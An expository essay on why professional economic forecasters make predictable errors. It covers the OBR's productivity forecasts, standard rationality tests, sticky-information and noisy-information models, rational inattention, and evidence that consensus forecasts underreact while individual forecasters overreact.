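# Why predictable errors persist in capable forecasting institutions

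## What makes a forecast error predictable

A forecast error is the difference between the outcome and the prediction. Most errors reveal little about the forecaster, because some events cannot be foreseen. An error is predictable when information available at the time of the forecast indicated its direction. Economists have looked for such errors since the 1960s, mainly in the published predictions of professionals such as business economists, central banks and stock analysts. These forecasters have training, data and good reasons to be accurate, so a lasting pattern in their errors needs explaining. It may also help others improve on their forecasts.

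Growth in UK productivity, or output per hour of work, slowed after the 2008 financial crisis, but the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the government's official forecaster since 2010, kept forecasting a return to roughly the old rate. Each time the recovery failed to come, the next forecast started from a lower level and again showed growth picking up. OBR economists conceded in *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* (2025) that its successive forecasts had been too optimistic. Most other forecasters made the same error, according to *The Missing Link*, a study from the National Institute of Economic and Social Research. Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2026), in *Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR*, trace the pattern to the OBR's model, whose equations pull each forecast back towards a past average. If the true average falls and nobody updates the model, every forecast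 climbs back towards the old average, and at long horizons the error settles at the full size of the fall.

Castle and colleagues tested whether anyone could have done better at the time. They tried a crude alternative that smooths over the previous two years, using only the data available at each date. Before the pandemic, its forecasts were substantially more accurate than the OBR's at horizons beyond about five quarters.

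That case became less clear in September 2026, when the Office for National Statistics published a new estimate of hours worked. Taylor (2026), in *Introducing our improved measure of productivity*, puts average productivity growth between 2009 and 2019 at 1.3% a year on the new method, against 0.7% on the old one. The slowdown remains but is smaller, so some of the OBR's apparent optimism was a fault in the statistics that was discovered only later. The OBR had already lowered its long-run productivity assumption ahead of the autumn 2025 Budget. The lower figure now looks to be below the average since the crisis, according to *Revision of labour* (2026) by the Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards. Anyone who marks down the OBR's forecasts to correct for past optimism may now be adding to the error.

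### Errors, revisions and the consensus

The size of an error is a poor guide to whether anyone could have foreseen it. A forecaster who predicted in late 2019 that the world economy would have an ordinary 2020 made an enormous error that no economic data available at the time would have prevented. A forecaster who is 0.2 points too low every year makes small but predictable errors. In *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969) treat an outcome as the sum of a part that a forecaster could in principle get right and a random shock, so even the best possible forecast misses by the amount of the shock.

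Suppose three forecasters predict this year's inflation. In January they forecast 2.2%, 2.4% and 2.6%, so the **consensus forecast**, their average, is 2.4%. In March energy prices jump, which should raise each forecast by 0.6 points. Two forecasters take this into account and move to 2.8% and 3.2% in April, but the middle one misses the news and stays at 2.4%. The consensus is now 2.8%. The **forecast revision**, the new forecast of an outcome minus the previous forecast of the same outcome, is +0.4 points. Inflation then comes in at 3.0%, so the **forecast error**, the outcome minus the forecast, is +0.2 points for the April consensus. A positive error means the forecast was too low (the OBR's productivity errors were negative).

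In this example the consensus moved by 0.4 when the news justified 0.6, which is **underreaction**, or revising too little. If the consensus had instead risen by 0.9 and inflation had come in 0.3 below the new forecast, that would have been **overreaction**, or revising too much.

The January consensus was 0.6 too low, which is the April revision (+0.4) plus the April error (+0.2). If forecasters keep revising until the official figure comes out, the error in today's forecast must equal the sum of all the revisions still to come, so predictable errors and predictable revisions are the same fault. Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates (2003) used this arithmetic in *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts* to test forecasts of UK inflation.

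### Why a rational forecast has unpredictable errors

Calling a revision too small requires a standard for the right size. The usual standard goes back to Muth (1961). *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* proposes that expectations are "essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory". Muth meant this as a description of how people behave, not as advice. The claim is also weaker than it sounds, because it does not require forecasts to be perfect or identical, or business people to do anything resembling the theorist's algebra.

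The benchmark that economists now test is a stricter version, **full-information rational expectations**, in which everyone sees all available information and uses it correctly. Write x for the outcome, Fₜ for the forecast of x made at date t, and Iₜ for all the information available at that date. The benchmark is then

Fₜ = E(x | Iₜ),

that is, the forecast equals the average outcome one should expect given everything in Iₜ.

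Suppose a forecaster's errors average +0.3 whenever the oil price has risen in the previous month. The oil price is public, so the forecaster could add 0.3 to the forecast in those months and be closer to the truth on average. The original forecast therefore did not make the best use of the information. The same reasoning applies to anything else in Iₜ, including the forecast itself, past revisions and past errors, so under the benchmark none of them can predict the error.

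Revisions work the same way. A forecaster who already knows that next month's revision will probably be upwards should make it now. Next month's revision will then respond only to real news, whose direction is by definition unpredictable. Bakhshi and colleagues describe the resulting path as spiky: a rational forecast approaches the outcome in irregular jumps, and smooth movement in one direction is a warning sign.

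Rational forecasts vary less than outcomes do, because the outcome equals the forecast plus an unpredictable error. Forecasters who never predict the deepest recessions or the highest inflation rates may therefore be doing nothing wrong. Muth already knew that reported expectations tend to understate changes, and regarded this as consistent with rationality.

The benchmark also assumes that forecasters want to minimize their squared errors, so that missing by two points counts four times as much as missing by one, in either direction. But they may have other goals, and a flood forecaster who would rather warn too often than too seldom will, for good reason, show a persistent bias. Eva and Winkler (2023) note in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation* that some economists defend survey forecasts on this ground.

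Why expect professionals to come anywhere near the benchmark? Muth's answer was profit. If theory gave substantially better predictions than firms were making, an insider could trade on the difference, run a better firm, or sell forecasts to the others. For most professional forecasters something like this holds:

- The US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in 1968, collects quarterly predictions of growth, inflation and unemployment from academics, banks and other businesses. Blue Chip Financial Forecasts is a monthly survey mainly about interest rates. Clients and employers stand to lose money on bad forecasts.
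- Central banks and the International Monetary Fund base policy and advice on their own forecasts. The OBR has a legal duty to assess its past accuracy at least once a year, as the OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) sets out.
- Equity analysts predict company earnings for investors, who can check the prediction against the accounts within months.
- Weather services can compare forecasts with outcomes every day, and forecasting tournaments rank their entrants by a numerical score. Developers of AI forecasting systems use similar scores to test them, and sometimes to train them.

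Reputation adds to this. In *The Record and Improvability of Economic Forecasting*, Zarnowitz writes that the public probably judges the economics profession mainly by how accurately it predicts the near-term economy.

### Three tests

All three standard tests are regressions. They fit a straight line through past data to see whether something known at the time of the forecast moves with what came later. Under the benchmark, the line should be flat and lie at zero. Even perfect forecasters would not produce exactly zero in a limited sample, so the analyst also has to check whether chance could explain the difference from zero.

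**Error on forecast.** Mincer and Zarnowitz regress the outcome on the forecast:

x = α + βFₜ + v,

where v is whatever the line leaves unexplained. A good forecast has α = 0 and β = 1. Subtracting Fₜ from both sides turns this into a regression of the error on the forecast,

x − Fₜ = α + (β − 1)Fₜ + v,

in which both the constant and the slope should be zero. A negative slope means that forecasts are too extreme. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.8, for example, outcomes average 4.6 after a forecast of 5 and 1.4 after a forecast of 1. A positive slope means that forecasts stay too close to the middle.

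Mincer and Zarnowitz also show how much a forecaster loses through such faults. The average squared error splits into three parts:

(average error)² + (1 − β)² × (variance of the forecasts) + (variance of v).

The average error is the *bias*, which a forecaster could remove by adding a constant to every forecast. The middle term measures *inefficiency*, which the forecaster could remove by stretching or shrinking the forecasts. No such correction reduces the last term. A slightly biased forecaster with a small last term can be more accurate than an unbiased forecaster with a large one.

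**Revision on earlier revision.** Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, uses nothing except the forecasts themselves. The test needs a series of forecasts of one fixed event, say inflation in December, made month after month as December approaches. With rₜ = Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁ for the revision at date t, the regression is

rₜ = c + d·rₜ₋₁ + noise,

and both c and d should be zero. If d is 0.3, a forecaster who has just raised the forecast by one point will raise it by a further 0.3 next time, on average. The news reaches the forecast in instalments, which is underreaction. If d is negative, forecasters tend to take back part of what they have just done, as one would expect after overreaction. Nordhaus calls forecasts that pass *weakly efficient*, because the test covers only the information contained in past forecasts. It has a practical attraction too: apart from the final step, it does not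 depend on the published outcome, so a later change in the statistics matters much less than it did for UK productivity. The drawback is that each event yields few revisions, and Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, looks at pooling several events for that reason.

**Error on revision.** The test that economists now use most joins the other two ideas. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, regress the error of the consensus forecast on the revision that led to it:

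x − Fₜ = a + b·rₜ + noise.

A positive b means forecasters underreact, and a negative b means they overreact. When b is positive, the outcome after an upward revision tends to be higher than the new forecast, so the revision was too small. If b = 0.5, forecasters should have moved another half point for every point they moved.

Economists who tested forecast errors against hundreds of variables, from oil prices to election dates, would eventually find one that appeared, by luck, to predict them. Choosing the predictor beforehand reduces this risk. Coibion and Gorodnichenko take their predictor, and the sign they expect, from theory.

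### Poor use of information, or missing information

A nonzero coefficient is evidence against full-information rational expectations, which assumes both that forecasters have full information and that they use it well. Either assumption could be false.

In the inflation example, the April consensus had risen by 0.4 and was still 0.2 too low. If a third of the panel always missed the latest news in this way, the error would be half the revision, and the error-on-revision test would give b = 0.5. Yet nobody on the panel reasoned badly, since two forecasters responded correctly to the energy prices and the third made a sensible forecast without knowing about them. Muth showed in 1961 that if some firms receive market news one period late, the average expectation behaves exactly as if every firm had the news and gave it too little weight.

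The average alone therefore cannot separate the two explanations, although the sign of b narrows the possibilities. Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that b is positive both in models where rational people update only occasionally and in models where they update constantly from imperfect signals. A negative b for the consensus would fit neither kind of model. One can also run the test on each forecaster separately. Even forecasters with little information know their own revisions, so a rational forecaster's revisions should never predict their own errors.

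Missing information also affects who could have corrected an error. Panel members submit their forecasts without seeing one another's new ones, so they cannot respond to the consensus revision the way a reader of the published survey can.

### Hindsight and real time

Researchers usually run these regressions on the whole record. This is an **in-sample** test, and it uses data that forecasters did not have when they made their forecasts. An **out-of-sample** test estimates the pattern at each date from earlier data only, corrects the next forecast accordingly, and checks whether the correction made it more accurate.

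The two can differ greatly. Suppose the error in an annual forecast (outcome minus forecast) is +1 in each of the first five years and −1 in each of the next ten. The average error is about −0.33, so a researcher in year sixteen finds that the forecasts were too high by a third of a point, and that lowering all of them by this amount would have reduced the total squared error by 11%. But a forecaster in year six has seen only errors of +1, so they raise the next forecast by a full point and turn a miss of −1 into a miss of −2. Correcting each year's forecast by the average of all past errors makes the forecasts worse until year eleven, when the past errors cancel out. Over years six to fifteen, the total squared error rises by about half. The bias was real, in the sense that the average error was not zero, but nobody could have used it to improve the forecasts. Mincer and Zarnowitz had noted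 that their own corrections work only if the process that generates the outcomes and the method of forecasting stay basically unchanged.

Eva and Winkler regard the out-of-sample test as the one that counts against rational expectations, because forecasters cannot fairly be blamed for missing a pattern that only later data reveal. In support, they mention the argument that when an economy occasionally shifts between regimes, perfectly rational forecasters need time to learn that a shift has happened, and their errors all fall on the same side while they learn. In a short record, these errors look just like bias.

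Something similar happens on a smaller scale when many forecasts concern one event. A single late shock can make them all wrong in the same direction, as Bakhshi and colleagues point out, so twenty misses may amount to one piece of bad luck. This partly applies to the OBR's productivity forecasts. There are dozens of them, but they concern a single long slowdown, so they are weaker evidence of a fault than the same number of independent misses would be. The strongest evidence against the OBR is the real-time comparison with a simpler rule, and even that depends on which figures count as the outcome. Castle and colleagues scored the forecasts against the latest figures they had, which the Office for National Statistics has since revised, while Eva and Winkler score forecasts against the first published figures.

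Out-of-sample tests can easily miss a real and stable bias, because there is little data early in the record from which to estimate it. Eva and Winkler accept this, but reply that researchers can rarely justify assuming that a bias is stable, and that finding a past bias is of limited use if it doesn't help anyone forecast better.

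## US inflation forecasts: why the average forecast moves too little

Economists usually use the Survey of Professional Forecasters to find out what well-informed people expected of the US economy. The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research started the survey in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990. In *Fifty Years of the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Croushore and Stark (2019) describe the panelists as people for whom forecasting is a major part of the job. They work at forecasting firms, banks, manufacturers and trade associations, and a few are academics. Most told the survey staff in 2009 that they use a statistical model, and nearly all adjust its output by judgement. Croushore and Stark, who have both run the survey, report that no model has consistently outperformed it.

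Each quarter, the Philadelphia Fed sends out its questionnaire on the day the government publishes its first estimate of GDP for the previous quarter. Panelists have about ten days to reply, most reply in the last few, and the results come out about three days after the deadline, according to the bank's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Panelists therefore start from the same new official figures, but they don't know what the others will forecast. Each survey covers the current quarter and the next four, so researchers can track how forecasts for most quarters are revised over several consecutive surveys.

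For decades researchers disagreed about whether the panel's inflation forecasts were rational. According to Croushore and Stark, Zarnowitz found some bias in 1985, Keane and Runkle found none in 1990 using the data as they had stood at the time, and Bonham and Cohen rejected rationality again in 2001.

### The 1.23 result

For 1969 to 2010, Coibion and Gorodnichenko compared the panel's average forecast of inflation over the current and next three quarters with the official figures as they stood a year later. They began with the older test, which regresses the error on the forecast. The panel passed, since neither the constant (−0.18) nor the slope (0.07) was distinguishable from zero.

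They then regressed the error on the revision. In the 2010 working paper the result is

error = 0.04 + 1.23 × revision,

with a standard error of 0.50 on the slope. When the panel raised its average forecast by 0.5 points, inflation on average came in about 0.6 points above the new forecast. The panel had moved less than half as far as it should have. Coibion and Gorodnichenko published a revised version in 2015 with the same broad conclusion.

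A panel can pass one test and fail the other if its forecasters are late to recognize both rises and falls in inflation. Their forecasts will be too low when inflation is rising and too high when it is falling, and these misses cancel out over forty years. The revision to the forecast, unlike its level, reveals which kind of miss is under way.

The estimate is about two and a half standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be due to luck, but it is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.25 to 2.2. The revision accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the errors, so most of the panel's error in a typical year remains unpredictable even with hindsight.

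Coibion and Gorodnichenko tested four other variables that had seemed to predict the panel's errors in earlier research: past inflation, short-term interest rates, oil prices and unemployment. When the regression controlled only for the forecast itself, all four still predicted the errors. When it controlled for the forecast revision instead, the first three lost most of their predictive power (the coefficient on past inflation fell from 0.29 to 0.01). Several apparently separate mistakes therefore look like one slow response to news. But even after controlling for the revision, inflation tended to come in below the forecast when unemployment was high. Coibion and Gorodnichenko concede that this may count against their explanation, though they suggest it could be a statistical accident.

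### Sticky information

Coibion and Gorodnichenko argue that the average forecast moves too little because forecasters, though rational, have limited information. They derive the same equation from two quite different accounts of why that information is limited.

In 2002 Mankiw and Reis proposed a model of **sticky information**, in which people update only now and then because updating has a fixed cost. Suppose that each quarter a share 1 − λ of the panel updates and learns everything there is to know, while the remaining share λ keeps its old forecasts. Chance decides who updates. The people who don't are then a random sample of the panel, and their average forecast is simply last quarter's average. With Fₜ for the consensus at date t and Eₜ for the forecast of someone with full information,

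Fₜ = (1 − λ)Eₜ + λFₜ₋₁.

Solving for Eₜ gives

Eₜ = Fₜ + [λ/(1 − λ)] × (Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁).

The outcome x equals Eₜ plus a shock v that nobody could have foreseen. Putting this in, with rₜ again for the revision,

x − Fₜ = [λ/(1 − λ)] × rₜ + v.

This is the error-on-revision regression, with b = λ/(1 − λ). Solving for λ gives λ = b/(1 + b), so a coefficient of 1.23 implies λ = 1.23/2.23, or about 0.55. Economists call λ the **information rigidity**, which is the weight that the average forecast keeps on old beliefs when news arrives. The average time between updates is 1/(1 − λ), or 2.2 quarters, which is between six and seven months. The 95% interval runs from just under four months to nearly ten.

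Suppose everyone expects inflation of 2.0%, and then news arrives that should raise the forecast to 3.1%. In the first quarter, 45% of the panel update to 3.1%, and the average forecast rises to 2.5%, which is 0.6 points too low. If no more news arrives, the average reaches about 2.8% the next quarter and 2.9% the quarter after that. Each revision is 0.55 times the previous one, so such forecasts would also fail Nordhaus's test of revisions against earlier revisions.

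### Noisy information

In the second account everybody updates all the time, but nobody sees the truth clearly. This is **noisy information**, and Coibion and Gorodnichenko trace it through work by Lucas in the 1970s to papers by Woodford and Sims around 2001 to 2003. Let x now stand for the underlying rate of inflation this quarter. Forecaster i receives a signal sᵢ, which is x plus some noise that is particular to that forecaster, and combines it with what they believed before:

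new forecast = G × sᵢ + (1 − G) × old forecast.

The best value of G depends on how much the forecaster can trust the signal. If V is the variance of the forecaster's uncertainty before the signal arrives and N is the variance of the noise, the best value is G = V/(V + N). A signal with no noise would justify G = 1. If there is any noise, the forecaster should move only part of the way toward the signal, because some of the apparent news is noise.

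Now average over the panel. If the noise differs from person to person, it cancels out, and the average signal is x itself:

Fₜ = G × x + (1 − G) × Fₜ₋₁.

The consensus has moved by G times the gap between the truth and the old consensus, and 1 − G times the gap remains. The remaining error divided by the revision is therefore (1 − G)/G. For forecasts further ahead, the error and the revision both scale with how much of today's inflation carries over, so their ratio stays the same. Unforeseeable shocks add to the error but don't change the ratio on average. A coefficient of 1.23 means that G is 0.45, so rigidity, which is 1 − G, is again 0.55.

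Suppose three forecasters all expect inflation of 2.0% when the underlying rate has risen to 3.0%, and their signals are 2.4%, 3.0% and 3.6%. With G = 0.45, they forecast about 2.2%, 2.45% and 2.7%. The average forecast rises by 0.45 points to 2.45%, which is still 0.55 points too low. Each forecast can be optimal given the signal behind it. The third forecaster, for example, was right to discount a signal that was 0.6 points too high. But someone who could see all three forecasts would know more than any of the forecasters. Averaging cancels the noise in the signals but not the discount each forecaster applied for it, so the average is predictably too low.

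If this is what happens, the coefficient should be smaller for small groups, because the noise cancels less completely in them. Results from the Livingston survey, an older panel that forecasts twice a year, are consistent with this. Coibion and Gorodnichenko find a coefficient of 1.02 for the whole panel, compared with 0.82 for commercial banks, 0.62 for non-financial businesses and 0.45 for academics. The comparison is only suggestive, because the standard errors are 0.20 to 0.25 and the groups may differ in other ways.

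The argument also assumes that the noise is specific to each forecaster. If a flawed official statistic skews every forecast in the same way, averaging does not remove the error, and the simple regression is no longer valid. Coibion and Gorodnichenko report nearly identical results from a method that allows for shared noise.

Year-ahead inflation turns out to be a rather extreme case. When Coibion and Gorodnichenko pool other variables, such as output, housing starts and interest rates, and look at quarters one at a time, the coefficients are smaller:

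| Forecasts | Coefficient | Rigidity | Months between updates (sticky) | Weight on news (noisy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US inflation over a year, 1969–2010 | 1.23 | 0.55 | 6.7 | 0.45 |
| Five US variables, 1968–2010 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 4.2 | 0.72 |
| Thirteen US variables, 1982–2010 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 5.0 | 0.60 |
| Five variables in twelve countries, 1989–2010 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 5.1 | 0.59 |

All four coefficients are positive and statistically significant, as are the separate coefficients for each of the twelve countries, which range from about 0.3 in Canada to almost 1 in Spain. The evidence that the average forecast underreacts is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the specific figure of 1.23. However, the revision explains only 2% to 5% of the variation in the pooled errors, so the pattern is widespread but usually weak.

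### Why incentives need not remove the error

Muth's argument that the chance of a profit would remove predictable errors hardly applies in either model. Under sticky information, a forecaster who updates every six months has judged that updating more often is not worthwhile. Under noisy information, individual forecasters have no predictable error of their own to correct. Paying the three forecasters in the example more for accuracy would change their forecasts only if it led them to look for better signals.

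Coibion and Gorodnichenko seem to go a little too far in concluding that the panel cannot exploit the pattern in real time because panelists cannot see the current average when they answer. Panelists can see last quarter's results, bond prices and other surveys, some of them monthly. If the consensus rose by 0.5 points last quarter, the sticky-information arithmetic implies a further rise of nearly 0.3 points this quarter, and any panelist could allow for that. The simple versions of both models have to assume that forecasters learn little from one another's published numbers. Sims (2006), in *Rational Inattention*, raises a similar problem with financial models in which people have limited information but read market prices without error. Because prices contain what everyone else knows, these models indirectly give people unlimited information.

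Readers of the published survey can adjust the new consensus forecast as soon as it appears, but this may improve accuracy only slightly. Coibion and Gorodnichenko cite Crowe's calculation that the adjustment would have reduced the average squared error of consensus forecasts by about 5% between 2007 and 2009. A correction that fits past data can also fail on new data.

Forecasters may also deliberately publish smoothed numbers to protect their reputations, and the simplest version of this explanation leads to the same equation. To test it, Coibion and Gorodnichenko looked at people with no such reputation to protect. Using only forecast revisions caused by oil price surprises from 1982 to 2009, the coefficient is 1.26 for the professional panel, 0.74 for households in the University of Michigan's consumer survey, and 2.01 for expectations inferred from financial markets, although the last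 figure has a standard error above 1. The professionals were the most accurate, with an average squared error of 1.2, against 1.4 for the markets and 2.4 for the households. Smoothing may still add to the rigidity of professional forecasts, but it cannot easily explain why households and bond traders are slow as well.

### Rational inattention

Inflation figures are public and the panelists all have them, so the noise in their information needs an explanation other than missing data. Sims explained it by **rational inattention**, the theory that people choose how much to learn because their capacity to process information is limited. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) showed that such a limit can affect behaviour in much the same way as noisy signals do. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017), which applies the idea to choices between separate options, states that the constraint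 is the decision-maker's own attention and would remain even if every relevant fact were available.

Sims measures capacity in bits, the unit that engineers use for telephone lines and internet connections. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For a forecaster whose uncertainty follows a bell curve, one bit cuts the standard deviation in half. In general, if V is the variance before learning and S the variance afterwards,

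bits = ½ log₂(V/S).

In the noisy-information model, S = (1 − G)V, where V is the variance of a forecaster's uncertainty about inflation before the quarter's new information, S is the variance after it, and G is the weight the forecaster gives that information. A forecaster with G = 0.45 therefore learns ½ log₂(V/S) = ½ log₂(1/0.55), or about 0.43 bits, about inflation each quarter.

Half a bit in three months is very little, even though the figure counts only information that reduces uncertainty about inflation and reaches the forecast, not everything a forecaster reads. Sims accepts that rational inattention can explain sluggish behaviour only if people devote a small part of their capacity to the economy. That is plausible for households, whose members have other things to think about, but less plausible for someone whose job is to forecast inflation.

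Sims distinguishes the effort of thinking about freely available information from the expense of "wiring", such as subscriptions and data lines, and the expense of investigation, such as surveying a company's customers. Only the first involves inattention in the strict sense. He argues that sophisticated investors who trade all day are uncertain mainly about things that nobody can look up for free. Professional forecasters are probably closer to those investors than to households, so the theory probably fits them less well. Much of the noise in their forecasts may come from real difficulty in predicting inflation, such as judging whether a jump in prices will last. The error-on-revision test would give the same coefficient whether the noise came from this difficulty or from inattention.

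Unlike plain noisy information, rational inattention predicts that people will choose to follow inflation more closely when more is at stake. In the simplest version, each bit of information takes a fixed amount of effort to process, and a forecaster minimizes squared errors plus effort. The forecaster then does best to reduce the variance to some level S, which depends on the effort per bit but not on the initial variance. Suppose S is 0.5. In turbulent times, with a variance of 2 before learning, the forecaster sets G = 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75, and the coefficient in the regression is 0.33. In calmer times, with a variance of 0.8, G falls to about 0.38 and the coefficient rises to 1.67. If the variance before learning is below 0.5, the forecaster does best to ignore inflation altogether, because the resulting errors are too small to justify the effort of avoiding them.

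Limited attention can also produce behaviour that looks like sticky information. *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Decision Problems* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2019) shows that people with limited capacity to process information may choose among a few distinct actions and repeat the same one, even when the information is free. An unchanged forecast therefore doesn't prove that the forecaster faces a fixed cost of updating.

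### Evidence for choosing between the models

Taken literally, sticky information would mean that more than half the panel ignores all news in a given quarter, shortly after the government has published new GDP figures. Coibion and Gorodnichenko find this implausible, and cite Andrade and Le Bihan's finding that European professionals change about three quarters of their forecasts each quarter. Coibion and Gorodnichenko suggest a looser reading, in which forecasters put new data into their models all the time but reconsider their overall view of the economy less often.

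A sharper test is to compare the coefficient across variables. Forecasters who update under sticky information learn about everything at once, so the coefficient should be the same for inflation, housing starts and interest rates. Coibion and Gorodnichenko strongly reject equality for the thirteen US variables and for the twelve countries, but only weakly for the five US variables with the longest record (p = 0.06).

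Noisy information allows for such differences and implies their direction. A series has high **persistence** when most of a change carries over to the next period. A signal about today's value is then more informative about the future, so forecasters should give it more weight, though less if the signal is noisier. Coibion and Gorodnichenko tested this on 60 country-variable pairs and found lower coefficients for more persistent series. The result for noise is more fragile. When they measure noise by the size of later revisions to the official data, it has no clear effect until they drop four outliers (consumption growth in France, Germany, Italy and Japan). When they measure it by how much forecasters disagree, the expected effect appears without any exclusions. They estimate that persistence and noise together explain about 20% to 30% of the differences.

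In an earlier paper they had followed forecasts after particular shocks, such as a jump in oil prices, a change in technology or a surprise decision by the Federal Reserve. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2008), in *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?*, found that after such a shock it takes between six months and a year for the average error to halve. They also compared two predictions on which the models disagree:

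- Under sticky information a shock should increase disagreement, because some people have heard the news and others haven't. Under simple noisy information everybody moves by the same fraction on average, and disagreement should not change. Apart from consumers' forecasts after oil price shocks, disagreement did not rise, which favours noisy information.
- If people allocate their attention sensibly, errors should fade faster after the kinds of shock that matter most. Under sticky information the speed should be the same for all of them. It was about the same, which favours sticky information.

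Professionals' errors did not fade any faster than consumers' errors. This fits poorly with the idea that news spreads from experts to the public. It also fits poorly with the simple idea that paying more attention makes people update their forecasts faster, since professionals presumably pay more attention.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko favor noisy information as the explanation for professional forecasters, and Croushore and Stark read their evidence the same way. The differences between variables are a good reason for this view, because the basic sticky-information model does not allow for them. But the equal speeds of adjustment after different shocks are a problem for the version of noisy information in which people choose what to attend to, and only that version would explain where the noise comes from. A later review by Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Kamdar (2018), *The Formation of Expectations,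 Inflation and the Phillips Curve*, finds the survey evidence increasingly at odds with full-information rational expectations, which is a safer conclusion than favoring either model. Both models also imply that individual forecasters' errors are unrelated to their own revisions, whereas many individuals appear to overreact.

### Calm periods, recessions and sudden shocks

If forecasters pay less attention when the economy is calm, rigidity should fall when the economy becomes more volatile and rise when it steadies. Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated the coefficient separately for each quarter, across all the variables in the survey, and smoothed the results. Rigidity fell from the late 1960s, through the high inflation and deep recessions of the 1970s, and reached its lowest point in 1983–84. At about that time the US economy became much steadier, a change economists call the Great Moderation.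 Rigidity then rose for the rest of the period, up to the late 2000s.

The theory implies this pattern, and the timing fits well. But the pattern consists of one long fall and one long rise, and much else about the economy and forecasting changed over the same forty years. Coibion and Gorodnichenko also suggest, but do not test, that the long calm may have made the recession of 2007–09 worse because forecasters and firms had stopped watching closely and were slow to react.

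Forecasters seem to become more alert after a recession begins, but with a delay. Rigidity is no lower than usual in the first quarters of a recession, when a faster response would be most useful. It then declines, and one to two years after the recession starts, Coibion and Gorodnichenko can no longer distinguish it from zero. It stays low for about two years before it recovers.

No forecaster could miss the shock of the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. In August 2001 the consensus forecast for US economic growth in the year to the first quarter of 2002 was about 2%. In a special survey in October it was −0.5%. To test whether such revisions were also too small, Coibion and Gorodnichenko allowed the coefficient to differ in the last quarter of 2001 and the first two quarters of 2002. In the data for twelve countries it fell from 0.74 to about −0.1, indistinguishable from zero. In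 the two sets of US data it fell to about −0.5 and −0.3, so the US panel overreacted. By February 2002 forecasters had reversed much of their cut to GDP growth, but not their cut to industrial production.

One event over three quarters cannot prove much, especially since the researchers chose it because they expected a fast response. But it is consistent with the evidence from the recessions, and neither basic model can account for it. Each model treats its parameter, λ or G, as a constant that people set once to suit average conditions. To fit these episodes, a model has to let people reconsider how much attention to pay as events unfold.

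A central bank that adopts an inflation target should make inflation steadier, so forecasters should pay less attention to inflation. Coibion and Gorodnichenko find that inflation targeting raises the coefficient by only about 0.1, and under most definitions of a targeting country they cannot rule out that it has no effect. Rigidity is higher in countries with more independent central banks, but the relationship is small and is estimated from only twelve countries. Moving the United States to Sweden's level of independence would add about half a month to the time between updates.

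Changes in attention make the error harder to correct in real time. In October 2001, a reader who applied the twelve-country average coefficient of 0.69 to the 2.5-point fall in the growth forecast would have lowered the forecast by another 1.7 points, to about −2.2%. Within four months, the forecasters were raising their forecasts.

Something similar happened in 2026. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the median forecast for consumer price inflation in the current quarter jumped from 2.7% to 6.0% at an annual rate. The previous forecast dated from before the US and Israeli strikes on Iran, which had sent energy prices surging, according to MPA's *Inflation forecast nearly doubles to 6%, raising pressure on mortgage rates* (2026). Averaged over that quarter and the next three, the forecast rose from about 2.6% to 3.5%. A coefficient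 of 1.23 would have called for nearly 1.2 points more, or 4.7%. (This is only a rough check, as these are medians for consumer prices, while the coefficient comes from averages for a broader price index.)

Three months later, in the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the panel lowered its inflation forecast for the third quarter from 3.0% to 2.3% and left its forecasts for the next two quarters at 2.5%. Given those forecasts, inflation could average 4.7% over the four quarters only if it had exceeded 11% in the second quarter. The panel's forecast for 2026 as a whole had barely changed, from 3.5% to 3.6%, so second-quarter inflation had not been that high.

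## Individual forecasters: why the same people revise too much

If noisy information fully explained why the consensus forecast adjusts too slowly, each forecaster would still revise by the right amount given what they knew. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues ran the error-on-revision test on individual forecasters in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020) and found that most of them revise too much.

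They used the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2016 and Blue Chip Financial Forecasts from 1983 to 2016, each with about 40 forecasters at a time. Together the surveys provide 22 series on 18 variables, including output, prices, housing, unemployment and interest rates. For each series Bordalo and colleagues estimated one coefficient for the consensus and another for all forecasters pooled. They also estimated a separate coefficient for each forecaster and took the median. Some of the results:

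| Series | Consensus | Individuals, pooled | Median individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | 0.56 | −0.22 | −0.20 |
| Inflation, GDP price index | 1.41 | 0.18 | −0.11 |
| Inflation, consumer prices | 0.29 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| Housing starts | 0.40 | −0.23 | −0.27 |
| Federal government consumption | −0.43 | −0.59 | −0.52 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Three-month Treasury rate | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
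| Ten-year Treasury rate | −0.02 | −0.19 | −0.24 |

The consensus coefficient is positive for 17 of the 22 series. The pooled individual coefficient is negative, indicating overreaction, for 14 series, and significantly negative at the 5% level for eight. Individual overreaction is common but not universal, and individuals clearly underreact when forecasting unemployment and short-term interest rates. But the individual coefficient is lower than the consensus coefficient in every series.

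The result for inflation measured by the GDP price index, the series behind the 1.23 estimate, depends on the method. The pooled coefficient of 0.18 is indistinguishable from zero, but pooling biases it upwards. Forecasters who tend to start too high usually revise down and still end up too high, so their revisions and errors are both negative, which looks like underreaction. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, let each forecaster have their own average error and found a coefficient of −0.20 for year-ahead inflation between 1970 and 2020, with a standard error of 0.07. They found the opposite for euro area output, with a coefficient of +0.41.

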